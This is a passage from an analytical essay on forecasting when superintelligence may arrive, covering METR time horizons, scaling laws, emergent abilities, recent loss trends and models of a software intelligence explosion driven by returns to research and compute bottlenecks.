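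The inference from similar brains to easy engineering is even weaker. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that this reasoning is wrong. Every generation of humans has new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people's brains will work less well than others' however hard it is to improve the best ones. Anyone can make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't mean they can make it better by adding one. AI Impacts gives the extreme case of a brain-dead person, whose brain may have much the same structure as a healthy person's, though this doesn't mean that an AI at the brain-dead person's level is almost as smart as a healthy person.

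This objection means that the similarity of human brains tells us little about how long AI will take to cross the human range. It doesn't prove that the range is wide, so we have to look at actual crossings. The first complete chess program played at about beginner level, and AI then took 49 years to cross the human range, the opposite of what Bostrom expected. On ImageNet, AI took at least 14 years to match an untrained person and then three to pass a trained one, which fits the narrow-range view. Mathematics fits it too, if we count the decades of AI research before GPT-3.

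For intelligence in general, the answer depends a lot on what "quickly" means. AI researchers worked for about seventy years before they had a program that could hold a sensible conversation on most subjects. If AI passes the best humans at nearly everything by the mid-2030s, Bostrom will have been right that the remaining stretch was shorter. But some people expected AI to go from village idiot to Einstein in months or even weeks, and that did not happen. Yudkowsky said in 2025 that he had underestimated how long it would take, but he did not withdraw the original essay's main point, that there is a lot of room above Einstein.

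Today's models may not be generally intelligent, in which case the crossing from village idiot to Einstein hasn't started and could still be fast. But someone who defends a fast crossing this way can't also claim that today's models are at the village idiot's level and about to reach Einstein's.

The argument also assumes that AI will move along the same line as the two humans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the problem of putting AI on a single scale. Narrow AI, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes it, performs its one function at least as well as humans do, yet it ranks below us on the scale because we can do many more things. If a model can prove theorems that no living mathematician could but fails at something an office assistant does every day, it has no obvious place between the village idiot and Einstein.

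### From one task to all of them

People in the field call this unevenness "jagged" ability. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with Litt, uses the word for abilities within mathematics alone. Unevenness can delay a broad target a lot, because the target is reached only when AI can do the tasks that take it longest to master.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of cognitive work, and each has a 90 percent chance of being within AI's reach by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that AI can do all 100 by then is about 1 in 38,000. If they all depend on the same advance, the chance is still 90 percent. The real chance is somewhere in between, because companies now use one general model for many kinds of work. If AI only has to manage 95 of the 100 kinds, the chance in the independent case rises to about 6 percent. So the phrase "virtually every cognitive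 task" in the definition of superintelligence sets a much easier target than "every cognitive task" would.

An occupation is harder to automate than any one of its tasks because the worker has to complete a sequence of them. If a job has 20 steps and AI does each one correctly 95 percent of the time, it completes all 20 without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. An AI that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better, but undetected mistakes may do real damage.

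Failures matter unusually little in mathematics, because people can discard them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got full solutions to roughly 6 percent of them, which was a historic success. The same success rate would be useless for a nurse or an air traffic controller. So an AI can be good enough to transform one field and far too unreliable for another, even if it is equally "smart" in both.

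An AI may be able to do a task but cost too much to replace the people who do it. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each of OpenAI's results very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the figure rises to between about $1,000 and $11,000 per result. That is cheap for solving an open problem in mathematics, but an AI that costs $100 per task won't replace a person who will do the same task for five dollars.

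Many occupations also require manual dexterity. AI Impacts cites the roboticist Aaron Dollar's estimate that in 20 years robots had covered less than 1 percent of the distance to human-level grasping. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated AI's dexterity below human level except on specific tasks. Robots have improved a lot since then. Superintelligence covers only cognitive tasks, so it could arrive before AI can do every human job.

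AI might be able to do AI research earlier than most other kinds of work, because nearly all of it happens on a computer and researchers can often measure whether a change improved a model. It still requires judgment about which experiments are worth running. This target matters more than most occupations for forecasting superintelligence, because Good's intelligence explosion would start there.

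Even AI researchers give very different dates for targets that sound almost the same. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for machines that can do every task was 2047. Other respondents were asked about machines that can do every occupation, and their median date was 2116, 69 years later.

Reliability, cost and robotics can't easily explain that gap. Both questions required machines to be better and cheaper than people, both included physical work, and both asked what would be possible rather than what employers would do. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come very close. I suspect people think of a test question when they hear "task" and of a surgeon or a plumber when they hear "occupation". If so, the answers show how differently people imagine the target, and it isn't clear which date to trust.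 Anyone who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 as "what AI researchers expect" leaves out a very different answer to a nearly equivalent question.

### One result, three targets

Imagine a forecaster in the spring of 2026, before AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics. The forecaster estimates how likely each of three things is to happen by the end of 2030. The probabilities in the table are made up to illustrate the method.

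| Target, by the end of 2030 | Belief before | Probability of the results if the target will be met | Probability if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the work of a research mathematician as well as the best humans | 50% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| AI does all of AI research without human help | 30% | 0.42 | 0.14 | 3 | 56% |
| Superintelligence | 10% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 18% |

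The forecaster gave the results a probability of about 22 percent, so the surprise is the same 2.2 bits in every row. But the results raise the odds eightfold for mathematics, threefold for AI research and twofold for superintelligence.

The results are strong evidence about the mathematician's job because solving problems is a large part of it. They are not conclusive, since the job also includes choosing worthwhile questions and explaining the answers. They are weaker evidence about AI research, which uses some of the same reasoning but depends more on experiments.

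A superintelligence would have to be able to do AI research, so in this example evidence about when AI will be able to do AI research is also evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Before seeing the mathematical results, the forecaster thought that if AI could do all of AI research by the end of 2030, there was a one in three chance that superintelligence would also arrive by then. The results barely change that chance. The forecaster's overall probability of superintelligence by the end of 2030 rises from 10 to 18 percent almost entirely because automated AI research has become more likely.

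Someone who thinks that skill at proofs has nothing to do with AI research would leave the last two rows almost unchanged. A person who expects superintelligence to follow very soon after AI automates AI research might put the fraction at 80 percent instead of a third. The same results would then raise their probability of superintelligence by the end of 2030 from 24 to 45 percent.

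## How the rate of progress turns a distance into a date

A forecaster who has chosen a target can get a date by estimating how far AI is from the target and how fast it is getting closer. Both estimates have to use the same measure of progress. Researchers have used the loss, training compute, test scores and the length of the tasks AI can complete. The loss changes most regularly, but it is the hardest to connect with anything people want to know.

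### What scaling laws predict

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, if the developer picks the best network size for each budget. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that separates the size of the network from the amount of text:

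L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger network and more text.

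DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used only slightly more computation, but it had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Although this difference in loss is small, Chinchilla was clearly more capable, scoring 67.6 percent on MMLU compared with Gopher's 60 percent.

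These formulas can estimate when models will reach a given loss. If compute grows fivefold a year, C^(−0.05) falls by about 8 percent a year. But nobody knows the loss at which a model could run a hospital or do AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would go with which loss values.

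### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) uses GPT-3's jump in accuracy at addition between 7 and 13 billion parameters as one of its standard examples. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected many cases, such as unscrambling words, where models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and then did much better. If abilities arrive like this, a forecaster can watch a score stay near zero for years and learn nothing about when it will rise.

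Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the suddenness came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, so as p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, the improvement was smooth. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

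The jumps are still real for someone who needs correct sums, such as an accountant, who has no use for a model that gets four digits out of five right. But a forecaster who measures how many digits are correct can see a jump coming that they would miss if they counted only perfect answers.

Later work is consistent with both views. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on several tests stayed at chance until the loss dropped below a certain value, even with gentler scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task in question, which made the jump appear earlier, and could then predict it for models with up to four times as much compute. Compute grew about that much each year in the early 2020s, so this method gives at most about a year's warning. OpenAI predicted further ahead with GPT-4, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute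 to estimate its success on a set of programming problems. That works only when small models sometimes succeed, so it can't predict an ability that no model has ever shown.

### What the rate is made of

Developers improve models by training them with more computation, by finding methods and data that get more out of the same amount of computation, and by adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during inference, when the model is in use.

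Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four to five times a year. For algorithms, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a gain of about four times a year, which is a halving time of six months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated about three times a year, or a halving time of 7½ months. The agreement between these figures is limited evidence, because Gundlach and colleagues studied the cost of running models and Epoch AI studied the compute needed to train them.

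Multiplying Epoch AI's two figures gives effective compute growth of about 13 times a year. Assuming capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would slow by about 60 percent if training compute stopped growing. The real slowdown would probably be larger, since researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

A smaller experiment gives a lower estimate. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, so much of what people call algorithmic progress seems to come from choosing better text. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or not quite a doubling each year. Their models were tiny by commercial standards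 and they used only public methods, so the leading companies may well have done better.

The growth in compute is also a poor guide to how much compute went into training some of the best current models. McCandlish, now at Anthropic, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' disclosures. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. At fourfold growth a year, that would have reached more than 2.5 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, over 25 times as much as most of these Claude models took.

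Reinforcement learning is the hardest input to express as effective compute. To see its effect, researchers need a measure of what finished models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one number by giving every model an ability θ and every test a difficulty b and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so researchers can compare two models that took different tests. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and 机器之心 reports these figures from it alongside OpenAI's losses.

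| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable. A forecast based only on how well models predict text would have missed the largest advance of 2024.

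### What could slow it down

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The tightest limits were electricity and chip manufacturing. A run of that size would need gigawatts of power, and connecting a power station takes longer than ordering chips.

It is easier to predict when money will run out. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs had been multiplying by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 trillion in eight years. Companies can pay for some of that growth out of revenue, but spending can't grow faster than the economy for long.

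Data is less of a limit than it seemed a few years ago. Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, but they can also generate text with models or filter what they have more carefully. Patel and Han's results suggest that there was a lot to gain from filtering. Algorithmic progress has no obvious physical limit, though new ideas may get harder to find. How much AI can help find them is a separate question.

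Reinforcement learning could run short of tasks with checkable answers. It may also have had a one-time boost, because when companies spent only a small part of their training compute on it, they could increase that amount tenfold without a larger budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does. Longer reasoning costs more every time someone uses the model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced tests was possible only with more expensive models, so rising scores can be misleading about what a dollar buys.

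### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), measures progress in working time rather than loss. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs an AI on each task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the 50 percent time horizon (the value of t at which the AI succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of H.

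A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people an hour and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

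In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the doubling time at seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. By May 2026 the tasks were too short for the best models, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a new version with longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

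The measure has several weaknesses, which don't all bias a forecast in the same direction. Its readings are very imprecise at long durations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. The working week that METR reported in November matches that upper figure.

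Making a task ten times longer for humans also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up METR saw then may come from measuring difficulty in human time. But this can't explain the later growth from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, because all of it was above that range. That growth is about 4.5 doublings in 19 months, or one every four months or so, though the figure is rough because the two measurements come from different sets of tasks.

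The largest doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Most have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, and the people METR timed had little background in them, as a new hire would. The November update added tasks that require judgment, and AI systems did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

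Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, they are about a year and a half behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than that between June and October, which would mean the gap is widening.

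### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, then

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

This example uses a current horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR could reliably measure with its older tasks. The targets are a month and a year of full-time work, and the doubling times are METR's fast and slow estimates from 2025.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
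|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

The slower doubling time makes either wait 75 percent longer, and the longer target roughly doubles the wait. The choice of target matters only somewhat more in this example because the wait depends on the logarithm of the target, so a twelvefold difference in targets has an effect similar to a less than twofold difference in doubling times. Errors in the current horizon matter least. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would change the wait by five to eight months. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the difference between four and seven months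 comes mainly from which years a forecaster uses.

In practice the target is far less certain than a choice between a month and a year. The AI Futures Project has used METR's trend to forecast when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80 percent horizon this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and added two other forecasting methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

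People disagree strongly about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. But the same assumption implies an infinite horizon after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. A small assumption about the curve can therefore determine the forecast for distant targets, and we can't yet tell from the data whether this one holds.

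If the task length AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months from the roughly 40 hours measured in November, it would reach the month-long target in 7 months and the year-long target in 20 months, in the summer of 2028. These dates are for when AI would succeed half the time at well-specified software tasks of those lengths. Estimating when superintelligence would arrive also requires estimates of how AI does on messier work and on tasks that nobody can complete.

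### The change of slope since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for four measures and checked how well each predicted the later data. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. There was no speed-up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools.

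The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of work. Epoch AI also couldn't settle on one growth rate, because several other curves fit the data nearly as well.

In Epoch AI's table, the best ECI score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the trend in best scores combines two separate speed-ups. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, though many people took Anthropic's speed-up as a sign that AI was accelerating its own development. If nostalgebraist is right, each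 company has sped up once, and the curve is not good evidence that more speed-ups will follow.

### The faster fall in loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent on (geometric) average. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47 percent, and an unreleased model's 0.732 to 48 percent.

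In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the speed-up at 4 to 10 times, and that the ECI has not sped up to match.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The forum writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and additional chips at once. If so, the loss would drop steeply for a while and then return to roughly its old pace. The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small,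 and Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact of the method.

Anthropic's losses offer a partial check on OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026) published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. They come from different data, so the two companies' levels aren't comparable. According to the values in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The last drop was about twice as fast as the earlier one, and even this probably overstates the change, because the last model is unreleased and the earlier ones were public. A general breakthrough in pretraining should have shown up at both companies. The pace roughly doubled at Anthropic but rose sevenfold at OpenAI, which suggests that much of OpenAI's steep drop was catching up, but that pretraining progress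 really has sped up.

A faster fall in loss also doesn't bring every ability closer by the same factor. OpenAI's score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, when the loss hardly changed. It rose by 27 points in the next 19 months, which include the steep drop in loss, so the gain per year was smaller.

### A new slope compared with a surprising result

In the illustration above, a forecaster who believes the doubling time is seven months expects to wait 49 months for a 2,000-hour horizon. If a new model turns out to have a horizon of 32 hours instead of 16, one fewer doubling is needed, so the wait drops by seven months however distant the target is. If the forecaster instead learns that the doubling time is four months, the wait drops by three months for every remaining doubling, or 21 months in total. A change in the doubling time therefore matters most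 for targets as far off as superintelligence.

An impressive demonstration can show that AI is further along than someone thought, but one result can't show how fast it is progressing. A model above the trend could be a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, and we can tell which only from later models. METR's time horizons have kept to the faster pace since 2024, so a single jump is an unlikely explanation for them. But OpenAI's loss has been falling steeply only since February. If gw is right, the decline will slow again once the company has used up its backlog, and a forecaster who divided the remaining distance by seven will have to choose a later date.

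## What happens to the pace when AI does AI research

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Until recently, human researchers did almost all the thinking behind better AI, and a company could get more of it only by hiring. Based on figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. Once AI can do the researchers' work, a company can add researchers by running more copies of a model. Every improvement in the software then lets it run more copies, or better ones, on the same chips. Because better AI would enlarge the workforce that improves AI, doubling times from before that point may no longer apply.

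That workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divided the 10¹³ or so tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that models produced on a test of AI research skills, in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts every chip OpenAI uses to run models, including those that serve customers. A twentieth of those chips could still run the equivalent of a million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands.

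AI can help improve both software and chips, but a company can use better software almost at once, while manufacturers take years to produce better chips. Most of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI software without more or better chips.

### A simple model of the feedback

Most estimates start from a model that the economist Charles Jones developed for whole economies. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company can run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips. Let I be all the research that anyone has put into the software so far. After full automation, the model is

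A = I^r

dI/dt = k · A

The exponent r is the returns to research effort, the number of times A doubles each time I doubles. In the second equation, the amount of research done each month is proportional to the number of AI researchers, and therefore to A. The constant k depends on the number of chips, which stays fixed.

For A to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But there are twice as many researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

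| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 59 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 550 years | 10 years | 29 months |

When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. When r is above 1, each doubling of the software's performance takes less time than the last.

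At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into just over 29 months. That is impossible because a chip can do only so much useful work, so r must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows where the limit is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts it between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the software that first automates AI research. The lower figure is the million-fold improvement in the last row of the table.

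Even if r is below 1, progress could surge at first. Suppose full automation arrives suddenly and makes research ten times as fast, so that the first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. With r at 0.7, each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but the pace does not fall back to its old level until the software is about 200 times as efficient, some 16 months later. Whether r is above 1 determines whether the acceleration sustains itself, but a company could make years of progress in one year even if it doesn't.

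### Estimates of r

The oldest objection to an intelligence explosion is that research has diminishing returns, and r is an attempt to measure them. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI developers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate pages from the training text.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing how fast software improved in three areas of AI with how fast the number of published papers in each area grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their results for vision and language alongside an older estimate for computer chess.

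| Field | Central estimate of r | Range (90 or 95 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range of r for language models lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it have obvious gaps. For example, language models use "residual connections," which let a signal skip layers of a network. That idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. Ho and Whitfill also measured research input using OpenAI's staff and computing power, and those figures imply an r just under 1.

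Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some software improvements only help large models. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from bigger computers, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But r could also be higher than estimated, since most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning.

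Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would speed up if these estimates are right. Their version of the model splits r into two parts:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

λ measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed up research, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. The researchers set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the time better software currently takes to double training efficiency. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

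This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. The λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually assume that the pace would less than double because people duplicate each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

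Most of the acceleration comes late. The first nine doublings would take 17 months, compared with about 40 months at today's pace, and the next nine would take about six weeks. If r drops below 1 after the first nine, when software has improved a few hundred-fold, AI will have gained a little over three years' worth of software progress in about a year and a half. That may or may not be enough to reach superintelligence.

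### Chips for experiments

In the simple model, researchers only have to think. Real researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and in a software intelligence explosion they have few extra chips for this. The pace therefore depends a lot on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing their experiments better. If σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips eventually adds almost nothing to the pace.

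*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a shortage of compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

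But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, each experiment now takes more computation than before, because the models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computation, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

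So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions. The second estimate is particularly shaky because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computation each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

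Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which σ is 1. Chips account for about two thirds of spending on AI research. If companies divide their money sensibly, a fixed stock of chips then reduces the effective r to a third of its measured value. The figure for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1. Chan and colleagues took the range of 1.2 to 1.9 from the same work and did not apply this correction in their 17-month calculation, though they discuss chips as a separate friction. The tenfold speed-up is best quoted with this correction.

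Software progress could also speed up a lot before a bottleneck stops it from going faster. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a σ of about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. If researchers and chips count equally in the formula, a σ of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to twofold. Under a post about this, a commenter argued that the ratio of researchers to chips has already changed by several factors of ten without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive as evidence for a higher σ, but less persuasive if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best models.

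Some evidence suggests that size matters. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most computation to find and test. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose study is one of Tadepalli's sources, retrained older network designs with and without later innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on scale. But researchers have long used small models to predict the loss of large ones, and a million AI researchers might find ways to predict more than the loss. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software, which would provide far better evidence than 27 observations of company spending.

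### Data, leftover human work and training time

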